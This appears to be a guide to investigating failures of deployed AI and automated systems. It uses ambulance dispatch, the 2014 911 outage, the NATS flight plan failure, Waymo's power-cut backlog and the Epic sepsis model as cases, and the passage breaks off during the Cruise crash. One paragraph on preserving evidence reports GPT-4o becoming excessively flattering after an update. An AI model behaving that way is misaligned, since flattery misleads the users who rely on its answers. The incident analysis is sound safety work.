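# Investigating failures of deployed AI and automated systems: lessons from ambulance dispatch and other safety-critical cases

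## What an incident investigation is for, and what dispatch software does

An incident investigation is an organised attempt to find out what happened when a system in use harmed someone, why it happened, and what would prevent a repeat. Investigators have done this for aircraft, railways and hospitals for decades. Operators of AI and other automated systems need it too, because tests before release cover only the failures that somebody thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use can produce other failures, for example when people attack a system or use it in ways its makers never expected.

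In a hypothetical case, an ambulance service lets an AI choose vehicles and routes. One week, the AI starts sending the wrong ambulances by the wrong roads. Patients wait longer than they should, and some die.

A brief search of the web and the news found no published investigation of a real case in which a learned model (software whose behaviour comes from fitting data, not from rules written by a programmer) routed ambulances and caused deaths. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a brief search can easily miss a coroner's file, and a service that never suspected its software would have published nothing. The nearest real case is in Seattle, where a learned model advises dispatchers on which callers can do without an immediate ambulance.

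### The four jobs of ambulance control

A control room takes each emergency call, chooses a vehicle, sends it and keeps track of it. Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software records the calls, tracks the vehicles and proposes or assigns one to each call. *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993), written after London's new dispatch software failed in 1992, gives the clearest account of what CAD replaced.

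Under London's manual system, a control assistant wrote the call details on a pre-printed form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end picked out likely duplicates and passed each form to an allocator for one of three divisions of the city. The allocator chose a vehicle using notes on where each one was and whether it was free. A despatcher telephoned the ambulance station or had the radio operator call the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

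Software now has a part in every one of these jobs.

When an emergency call comes in, dispatch software finds the address in a gazetteer, an index of places with their map positions. In Copenhagen, according to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, the caller's mobile phone also sends its position automatically, though the dispatcher still asks for the location. The call-taker then judges how urgent the case is, which is called triage. Many services use structured protocols for this, and *DispatchMAS* describes one national set that leads call-takers through questions about symptoms. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), describes newer tools that transcribe the call live and flag keywords.

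**Choosing a vehicle.** The software compares the incident's location with the positions of free vehicles and proposes one. The London system's designers wanted the call taker to accept that proposal and handle the incident to the end, with a human allocator stepping in only for the most complex cases.

The software sends the incident details to a terminal in the ambulance. The London inquiry team thought this could get a crew moving within a minute in simple cases.

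A location system reports where each vehicle is, and the crew press buttons to report whether they are free, on their way or at the scene. The control room also uses this information to position idle vehicles so that they can reach the next call sooner. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes one such function in London, Active Area Cover, which is meant to keep ambulances spread across the whole city in real time.

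Dispatch software uses the tracked positions of vehicles to choose which ambulance to send. If a vehicle's recorded position is ten minutes old, the software can pick the wrong ambulance even when its method for finding the nearest one works correctly. The London inquiry team counted the gazetteer, the radio system, the communications interface, the vehicle terminals and the location system as parts of a CAD system alongside the dispatch program, and an investigator could mistake a fault in any of them for a bad decision by the program. Staff roles also vary between services. In Copenhagen, medical dispatchers assess urgency and technical dispatchers send the vehicles, so "the dispatcher overrode it" could refer to either.

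### Where services use learned models

Call triage is the best-documented use. Dispatchers rely on what a frightened caller tells them, and when that is ambiguous they may overestimate or underestimate the urgency of a case, as *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* notes. Researchers have studied cardiac arrest most. Up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls as evidence that machine learning could help. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that in Danish research, software from the company Corti detected cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers but raised more false alarms.

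Seattle's fire department says Corti's software has monitored all 911 medical calls since December 2023 and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suited to a nurse-staffed phone line instead of an ambulance.

Travel-time prediction is closer to the invented case, but there is less evidence that services rely on learned models for it. *Utilising artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems* lists work by Boutilier and Chan that predicted travel times and demand in Bangladesh, but only in a simulation on past data. CADTH's *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Health Care*, a Canadian survey of the field, cites an earlier review which concluded that many such tools may need more testing on new cases as they arrive before emergency services use them.

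Software for positioning ambulances is already in use. The Israeli volunteer service United Hatzalah stations ambulances where an algorithm predicts the next calls, using past emergencies, traffic, weather and demographics. In i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*, one of the service's vice presidents says the predictions are about 90 percent accurate. The operator's figure means little without knowing how close a call must be to the prediction to count as correct.

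How common any of this is remains unclear. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of US 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Because that figure includes centers that are only evaluating AI, it does not show how many use it. Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, drew on 236 publications and describe AI use in this field as inconsistent and poorly understood.

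### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

"AI" in a control room can mean different kinds of software, and an investigator needs to know which kind made the decision. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "send the nearest free ambulance", so an investigator can read it and work out by hand what it should have produced. With a learned model, which has no written rule to read, the investigator has to run the same version on the same inputs, then change the inputs and study how the output changes. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, so the investigator may need a record of the earlier steps to understand its final action.

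Real products mix them. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* describes a system in which a fixed rule checks whether a 911 caller is within 200 metres of a car crash already in the dispatch system. If so, a voice agent answers and asks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If the caller says yes, the agent explains that help is on its way and that most callers can hang up. Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, and this one is fairly limited. According to the district, it handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash.

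If someone 150 metres from that crash called because their father had just collapsed, the rule would send the call to the agent, as its author intended. Getting help to the father would then depend on the agent recognising that this was a different emergency. An investigator who examined only the agent would miss the rule's part in any failure.

Most of the well-documented failures of automation in emergency services involve software that follows fixed rules. Investigators of AI failures can still learn from them, because people come to depend on both kinds of software in much the same way. They plan staffing around it, lose practice at the older method and stop checking its output when checking takes time. The design of London's 1992 ambulance dispatch system required such dependence. The inquiry team observed that staff would need absolute confidence in the system, and that regular attempts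 to second-guess it would impair its performance.

Seattle's design is less strict, since dispatchers may ignore the prompts without penalty. The department's medical director credited Corti's technology with a 50 percent rise in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32 percent. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of other changes in those months. But if he is even partly right, the prompts changed where patients went even though dispatchers were free to ignore them.

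Investigators of AI failures can learn a lot from older cases about bad input data, rushed launches and unrehearsed fallbacks (the procedures or second systems used when the main one fails). These cases are almost no help in explaining why a learned model produced a particular output, or in understanding a model whose behaviour changes after retraining.

### Incident, near miss, hazard, contributing factor, counterfactual

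An incident is an event in which a system in use caused or contributed to harm, though legal definitions vary. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some definitions of an incident include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm.

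Taylor, in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, relays a local station's report that an AI agent on the non-emergency line in Craighead County, Arkansas, told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although the county's practice is to send an officer to every crash. If nobody was harmed, these were near misses. If one caller had an injured passenger who waited longer for help, that call was an incident, even though the software did the same thing each time.

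A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. If a bridge closes and a route planner's map still shows it as open, the hazard exists from the day of the closure. People often know of hazards well in advance. In Seattle, a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that this warning had not been addressed when the department began using the technology on live calls.

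A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse without being enough to cause it alone. If the ambulance that reaches the closed bridge also has a new driver who doesn't know the area, the driver's inexperience is a contributing factor.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the system had behaved correctly and everything else had been the same. If, in the invented case, an ambulance arrives after 17 minutes and the right one would have taken 9, the software is responsible for 8 of the 17 minutes. Whether those 8 minutes caused the patient's death is a separate medical question.

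These terms can settle arguments, or at least show where the disagreement lies. The OECD's monitor of news reports about AI has an entry on Seattle, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), which classes the case as an incident with death among the harms. The entry's text, labeled "AI generated", links the software to a wrongful death lawsuit. Beekman's dates do not support that link. Pamela Hogan, a retiree, called 911 in 2022, was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never got care, and her estate is suing over her death. The department says the live prompts began in December 2023, so removing them would have changed nothing about her call.

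That reasoning depends on the date being right. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given dispatch systems "in cities like Seattle" real-time support since 2019, and the department had already rebuilt its call-taking around Corti's software by the time Hogan called. An investigator would want to see the system's logs from 2022 before ruling anything out. Whatever those logs show, there is a hazard today, because the nurse line is still exempt from the normal limits on ambulance response times, a model now steers callers towards it, and the city does not track how long they wait.

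### Three inquiries with different purposes

A death like Hogan's can lead to three separate inquiries, and people often take the findings of one for the findings of another.

A safety investigation is meant to prevent similar incidents. It covers any condition that contributed, including those for which nobody deserves blame, and ends in recommendations. A legal inquiry assigns liability. In a negligence suit, broadly, the court asks whether someone owed the patient a duty, failed to meet it and so caused the harm, and it can ignore software flaws that don't bear on those questions. An internal post-mortem is the organisation's own written account of what happened, why, and what will change. The staff who write it know the system best and can start the same day, but they work for the people whose decisions they are describing.

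The London inquiry was mostly a safety investigation. Its terms of reference covered the circumstances of the failures and the lessons to be learned. Its members were the chief executive of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former conciliation officer. They treated all evidence as confidential, which makes it easier for staff to talk. They left the question of whether the failure had caused any deaths to the coroners' courts, and noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a patient's death. They were not fully independent, because the regional health authority that appointed them also managed the ambulance service.

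Mixing these purposes causes problems. A dispatcher who expects her words to be used in a lawsuit will say less about why she stopped checking the software's choices, which may be exactly what a safety investigator needs to know. People can also mistake a court's finding that nobody was liable for a finding that the system is safe. Sidhu and colleagues list identifying causes, improving accountability and reducing repeat incidents together as benefits of collecting and analysing incident reports. A single interview often can't serve all of these purposes, although the same logs can.

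Whatever its purpose, an investigation follows a fairly regular order. Staff notice the failure and switch to a fallback so that patients still get ambulances. Someone secures the logs, recordings and software versions. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, look for causes and compare the harm with what would have happened without the failure. They then report their findings and recommend changes, and months later somebody checks whether the changes have lasted. The stages overlap in practice. For example, someone may have to secure the logs while the control room is still working from paper, because the system can overwrite them.

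## Noticing the failure and keeping the service running

Investigators can't study a failure until someone notices it, and people still need ambulances in the meantime. Even a small fault can do great harm if it lasts for hours. How long it lasts depends on how soon staff notice it, how quickly they reach someone who understands it, and whether the fallback works.

This can go wrong in several ways. Sometimes no alarm sounds, or the backup has the same fault as the main system. The people who are supposed to step in may get more requests than they can answer. A model can also keep producing output that looks normal but is wrong, so there is no breakdown to notice.

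### No alarm: the US 911 outage of April 2014

A 911 call in the United States may pass through several companies' networks before reaching a call centre. In 2014 the company Intrado ran two hubs, in Englewood, Colorado, and Miami, that determined which call centre should receive each call. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), an inquiry by the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, explains how the Englewood hub stopped delivering most of its calls and why Intrado's staff took hours to find the cause.

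Many call centres still received calls over an older type of telephone line. For each call to one of these centres, a module in the hub's software reserved a line and logged the reservation under a new number. Intrado had set a maximum for these numbers, which was 40 million according to IEEE Spectrum, quoting the Washington Post. The numbers reached the maximum at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April. From then on the module reserved no more lines, and callers to these centres heard a busy signal. Calls to centres with newer lines still went through, so the hub never failed completely.

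The hub issued no alarm for the first hour. At 12:54 a.m. it began issuing alarms, eventually several thousand, but classed them as minor because Intrado's system administrator had accepted a default setting. According to Washington State's 911 office, the software also grouped the alarms into a summary, so staff did not see how serious the problem was. Minor alarms did not trigger an automatic switch to Miami.

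Call centre staff were quicker to notice. CenturyLink, the phone company that had hired Intrado to route calls in Washington State, heard from its call centres and says it warned Intrado at 12:58, but Intrado's timeline puts the warning at around 2:00. The FCC's report gives both times. An investigator would want both companies' phone records, because they would show whether the hour was lost before CenturyLink passed the warning on or before Intrado understood it.

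CenturyLink had a separate outage in northern Oregon that night, and for several hours the engineers treated the two as one problem. They found the real fault at about 6:00 a.m. and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once. By then more than 6,600 calls had failed to get through. Early reports had put the number at roughly 4,300, and Intrado was still correcting its figures in September. The outage hit 81 call centres in seven states, in counties with more than 11 million people, though it appears that nobody died.

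In northern California, the outage blocked calls from only two mobile networks, and a partial loss of calls at one in the morning looks much like a quiet night. None of the affected call centres noticed the outage. Their managers learned of it when FCC staff contacted them during the inquiry.

Some outside companies, however, could see the fault clearly. AT&T, whose own network was working, was getting alarms by 2:20 a.m. and worked out from signalling messages that calls were timing out after they reached Intrado. TCS supplied routing instructions for Comcast's internet phone customers, and the call centre that received each call would normally ask TCS for the caller's location. An alarm went off when TCS received far fewer of these requests than it had routed calls. TCS told Comcast at 2:45, and the two companies sent Comcast's calls to a staffed backup centre.

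TCS's alarm measured whether calls were arriving, while Intrado's measured whether a component had reported a serious fault, which depended on someone having classified that fault correctly beforehand. After the outage, Intrado added an alarm based on the percentage of calls each hub completes in a 15-minute period. An alarm like that could have sounded at about 12:10 a.m. on the night of the outage, some 45 minutes before the first minor alarm.

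An ambulance service could build a similar alarm based on the share of urgent calls in which a crew reaches the patient within a set time. It would work whether the fault lay in the map, the radio or a model. A small service may take only a few urgent calls in 15 minutes, though, so it would have to use a longer period or accept more false alarms.

The usual fallback also failed in most places. When a call centre loses its lines, its calls normally go to a neighbouring centre, but many neighbours depended on the same hub in Englewood. Brunswick County in North Carolina transferred its calls to a backup centre and lost none. Elsewhere, staff gave out ordinary ten-digit phone numbers through social media, public announcements and highway signs.

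Communication was also poor. Three Washington call centres that phoned CenturyLink spent half an hour on hold, and one of them said that many of the warning emails CenturyLink sent at about 3:00 a.m. had wrong addresses. CenturyLink later paid $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million in settlements with the FCC, which concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage and that the companies had not notified the call centres in time.

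### The same fault in the backup: UK flight plans, August 2023

Intrado's backup in Miami worked as soon as staff used it. NATS, which runs most UK air traffic control, had a backup that took over immediately and then failed in the same way as the main system.

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace first files a flight plan, which gives the route as a series of waypoints (named positions on the map). NATS's software takes each plan, works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and passes those details to the controllers. On 28 August 2023 one plan stopped it. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK's aviation regulator appointed, sets out what happened:

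1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. One of its waypoints was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the code DVL.
2. Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to its own format and added extra waypoints, as it normally does. One of these was Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL.
3. NATS's software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
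4. The next candidate was Deauville. The software searched the original plan for DVL, found it and accepted Deauville as the exit point. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake.
5. According to this result, the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software was designed to treat an impossible route as possibly corrupt data, so it disconnected itself from the controllers' system.
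6. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself too.

All of this took about 20 seconds. The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of waypoints.

The main and backup systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware because NATS had mainly wanted protection against hardware failures. A service that backs up a learned model with a second copy has the same weakness. If the first copy picks the wrong road for a given call, the second will normally pick it too. A useful backup would have to work differently, for example by applying a simple fixed rule.

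NATS argued that a complete stop had been the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were. This is partly convincing, since a wrong flight plan on a controller's screen could be far more dangerous than a missing one, and nobody reported a safety problem caused by the failure. But in June 2024 NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have set the faulty plan aside for staff to handle and continued processing the rest. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had left out the relevant check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. So stopping everything was not the only workable design, and NATS had lost a safeguard without ever knowing it existed. An operator that retrains a model can also lose a safeguard unknowingly, unless someone tests the new version on the cases that the old one handled well.

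Staff fell back on entering flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals and could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled in a typical busy hour. They mainly updated the details of aircraft already in the air. This kept flying safe, but NATS had to cut departures sharply. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

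NATS estimated that expanding its manual fallback to match 80 percent of the software's capacity would require about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, and that manual entry on that scale would produce more errors. The panel accepted that this was not worth doing. Ambulance services face the same trade-off, but they can't postpone emergencies, so they have a stronger case for paying for spare capacity.

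The length of the failure had a lot to do with how slowly NATS called in people with the right knowledge.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems disconnect. Staff begin to enter plans by hand. |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software. |
| 09:06 | NATS first contacts a system specialist, who is on call at home. |
| 10:12 | The specialist and the duty manager agree that the specialist should come in. |
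| 10:43 | NATS tells Eurocontrol that it needs limits on flights. |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives. |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert. |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out. |
| 12:39 | The design expert holds a call with Frequentis Comsoft. |
| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft tells NATS how to isolate the faulty plan. |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes. |
| 18:03 | The last limits on flights end. |

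Restarting the software could not have helped, because a separate message system upstream kept each plan in a queue until the software confirmed it had been processed. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, and the message system sent it again each time the software reconnected. NATS's engineers knew each system well but knew less about how the two interacted. Frequentis Comsoft's engineers did understand this, and they gave the crucial instruction 19 minutes after the call began.

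Calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, earlier would probably have saved less than four hours, because the company said that the engineers' work that morning had let it rule out several causes quickly. Still, the delay is hard to defend. The controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours, so when the software stopped at 08:32, NATS had a deadline of 12:32. The call with the manufacturer came seven minutes after that deadline.

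The panel gave several reasons for the delay. It was a public holiday, so the specialist was at home and had to travel for an hour and a half to carry out a full restart. The engineers followed a procedure for escalating the problem one level of support at a time. NATS made decisions jointly, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident. A time limit would have helped, such as a rule requiring staff to phone the manufacturer after 30 minutes, whatever else they were trying.

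The airports and airlines that had to deal with the passengers were also slow to hear of the failure. TUI, a holiday airline, learned of large delays at 10:04 from its own operations centre in Germany. One group of regional airports found out from BBC News.

### Too many requests for help: Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

Many automated systems depend on people to handle the cases the software can't. This works as long as these cases arrive a few at a time.

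Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in those areas went dark. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a human at a remote centre to confirm that it should go ahead. The company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

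At a later hearing at San Francisco City Hall, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any one time to help its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet has more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 for each person (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). That may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same moment.

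Such a team can fall behind quickly. Suppose that 70 people each take one minute per request, so that together they answer 70 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute, even though the staff are working as fast as before, and after 20 minutes there are 600 cars in it. A car that joins the queue then will wait more than eight minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

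Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which are the main source for the timing of the response. At 4 p.m. the company told a newspaper that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote that one of them was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Mawakana later said that the cars had cleared the reported locations before 7, but the mayor did not hear this until 8:24.

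City officials had trouble reaching Waymo that evening, and the company later apologised. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records officials' complaint that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to emergency services and other city staff. An operator planning for a surge in requests from its own machines can easily overlook its emergency phone line. In San Francisco, the fire service needed that line just when the remote staff were busiest.

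An alarm on the success rate, like the one Intrado added, might not have helped here. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. If those reports were complete, more than 99 percent of the crossings went well. The few cars that got stuck still mattered a lot, because one stopped car can block a street. Waymo would have learned more by tracking how long the oldest unanswered request had been waiting.

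The sources disagree about why the cars stopped. CBS News reported that they lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's post doesn't mention this and gives the backlog as the cause. The difference matters because extra staff can answer more requests but can't reach a car that has no signal. Both explanations may be true of different cars, and each car's logs would show whether it sent a request and when it received an answer. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. If remote staff deal with each car separately, they may tell one to go while the car in front of it is still waiting.

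Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions less hesitantly and request human confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue. Its safety depends on how often the human check had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's post gives no figure for that. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for emergencies. The two remedies are compatible, and backup staff would also help in emergencies that nobody has programmed the cars to recognise.

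Waymo cars drew another complaint on 4 July 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the mayor contacted the state about cars that had made a holiday traffic jam worse. That jam may have had different causes, so it isn't good evidence that the December remedy failed.

An AI that chooses ambulance routes and passes uncertain cases to a dispatcher would have the same weakness as Waymo's cars. A flood could close 20 roads in an hour and make the AI uncertain about most of its calls, while also causing more emergencies. Waymo could stop taking passengers, but an ambulance service has to keep running. It therefore needs to know how many cases its dispatchers can handle by hand in an hour, and to have a simple rule for the AI to follow when no dispatcher answers.

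### Wrong output from a working model: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, built a learned model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

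Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from late 2018 to late 2019. They used standard clinical criteria to determine which patients had developed sepsis and when, then looked only at the scores from before that point. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7 percent.

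One of their measures was the chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect model would get 1, and a coin toss would get 0.5. The Epic model got 0.63, while Epic had given its customers figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Only about 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

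A hospital could use this model for years without noticing any of that. The scores kept arriving on time, and some of the alerts were correct. When the model missed a patient, staff saw no alert, and doctors usually recognised the sepsis anyway. If a patient died, the death looked like any other death from sepsis. The researchers found the misses only because they started with the patients who had developed sepsis and then checked their scores.

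These results come from one hospital, and the model may have done better in others. A later study from the same university, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common early test for sepsis. One likely reason is that the model's inputs included things doctors do when they already suspect an infection, such as ordering antibiotics. The score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem, which makes the model look accurate without making it useful.

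In 2022 Epic released a revised model that relied less on such orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures are for the older version, so a hospital can't use them to judge the revised one. It can still use the same method, which is to take the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check what the model's scores were before anyone suspected it.

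An ambulance service can do the same with a routing model. It can check whether another free vehicle or a different route would have been faster in calls where a patient waited too long. It should also check a random sample of ordinary calls, because otherwise it won't know how often the model is slightly wrong.

### What to monitor

Averages can hide a serious failure, so a service should measure outcomes separately for different districts, times of day and groups of patients. Suppose an ambulance service takes 1,000 urgent calls a week and 50 of them come from one district. If a routing fault adds eight minutes to every journey in that district, the district's average rises by eight minutes, but the average for the whole service rises by only 24 seconds, which most managers would take for normal variation.

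Splitting the data, however, produces more false alarms. A service that watches 100 groups, and raises an alarm for any result that would occur by chance one week in 20, will get about five false alarms a week. Staff will soon ignore them, much as Intrado's staff overlooked thousands of minor alarms. One solution is to investigate a group only when it stands out for several weeks in a row. But a fault that kills patients within days needs a faster response, so a very large change should trigger an alarm at once.

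The age of the input data is easier to monitor. When a feed of vehicle positions freezes, the last positions still look plausible. An alarm can check how long ago each vehicle's position was updated. It should use the oldest update, because a single out-of-date position barely changes the average. The service can check road closures and traffic data in the same way.

Overrides, where a dispatcher rejects the software's choice, can give an early warning. If dispatchers in one area suddenly start to reject more of its proposals, they may have seen a problem that no automatic check covers. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software is good or that dispatchers have stopped checking it. A service can learn more by asking dispatchers for a short reason for each override and by reviewing a sample of the proposals they accepted.

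Complaints from patients, crews and other agencies matter for the same reason. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The share of failures that monitors miss may be higher, since a study of recorded incidents leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Cloud services differ from ambulance control in many ways, so the figure won't transfer exactly. But complaints shouldn't be left to the public relations department. A crew member who says "it keeps sending us the long way round" should be able to reach someone who can check the route that same day.

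A warning helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. For each shift, a service can name one person who may take the software out of use without asking permission, and write down in advance the readings at which they should do so. Staff also need regular practice with the fallback, because they may have to use it at a very bad time, as London's ambulance control room did when it had to go back to paper on New Year's Day 2017.

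## Keeping the evidence and giving investigators access to it

While a control room is relying on its fallback, the evidence of what went wrong can disappear, even if nobody wants to hide it. Many systems keep their logs in a fixed amount of space and write new entries over the oldest ones. Suppliers install updates overnight, and restarting a program clears whatever it held in memory. Engineers trying to restore service change one setting after another, and may not remember later which settings applied when the failure began.

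A service has to put patients first, so it can't leave a broken system untouched until investigators arrive. It can prepare a single command that copies the logs, settings and current data to separate storage, and require staff to run it before any restart. Someone should also switch off automatic deletion, ask the supplier in writing to do the same, and note the time of every change the engineers make. The EU's AI Act also limits how far a company may alter some systems before it notifies the authorities.

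### What to save

For software that follows fixed rules, staff should save enough information to rerun a disputed decision and to show what people saw and did at the time.

| What to save | How it disappears | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: call details, vehicle positions and road closures, with arrival times | New positions replace old ones within seconds | Whether the program had correct, current data |
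| Software versions of the dispatch program and every connected system | An update replaces them | Which rules applied |
| The map and address index | The supplier issues a new edition | Whether a closed road still counted as open |
| Configuration, such as alarm levels and station boundaries | Engineers change it during the repair | Whether a setting caused the decision |
| Logs and alarms, with each computer's clock error | New entries overwrite them | The order of events |
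| Operator screens, as recordings or screenshots | The display refreshes | What the dispatcher could have known |
| Voice recordings of emergency calls, radio traffic and calls to the supplier | The recorder deletes them after a set period | When people noticed, and what they asked for |
| Rosters, messages, overrides and handwritten notes | People throw them away | Who did what, and why |

Clock errors are easy to overlook. If the dispatch computer's clock runs 90 seconds behind the voice recorder's, the log can make it look as if the computer assigned an ambulance before the caller gave an address. Records of what operators saw on their screens also matter, because a log may show that the program issued a warning but not that another window covered it.

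Investigators also need the history of the system's design. Sidhu and colleagues include in this history changes made after launch, documented safeguards, registers of accepted risks, and the ways staff could escalate a problem. Without a record of the earlier version, NATS would have had trouble discovering that its rewritten software lacked an old safeguard.

If the system uses a learned model, staff must also save the file containing the numbers set during training, because the model's behaviour depends on them. Recording the product's name is not enough, because a supplier can retrain a model several times under the same name. Staff also need to save the preprocessing code, which prepares data for the model. Suppose this code replaces a missing traffic speed with the city's average. The model then receives an ordinary speed for a flooded road with no cars on it, and an investigator who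 tests the model alone will find nothing wrong.

Staff should save thresholds too. If a manager raises the score above which software alerts a dispatcher from 0.70 to 0.75, a call that scores 0.72 no longer triggers an alert, even though the model hasn't changed. For a routing model, staff should keep the scores of both the route it chose and those it rejected. A training-data record should give the source of the examples, the period they cover and what the developers left out. Investigators might then quickly see, for example, that every trip in the data took place before a bridge closed.

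*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. Its examples show why investigators need more than the model file. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The month before, an OpenAI update had made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so investigators would need a record of every change and how the company had tested it.

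Keeping the evidence creates a privacy problem, because emergency recordings contain medical details, and removing names may not stop someone from identifying a patient. A service can seal the complete copy, give investigators only what they need and record each time anyone opens it. It can also compute a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents) and give the hashes to an outside party.

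### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise filed both firms' reports with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her back into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact, at 18.6 mph,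 ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car's software calculated where the impact had occurred from the objects its sensors had been tracking just before the collision, and it chose its next action based on that location. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

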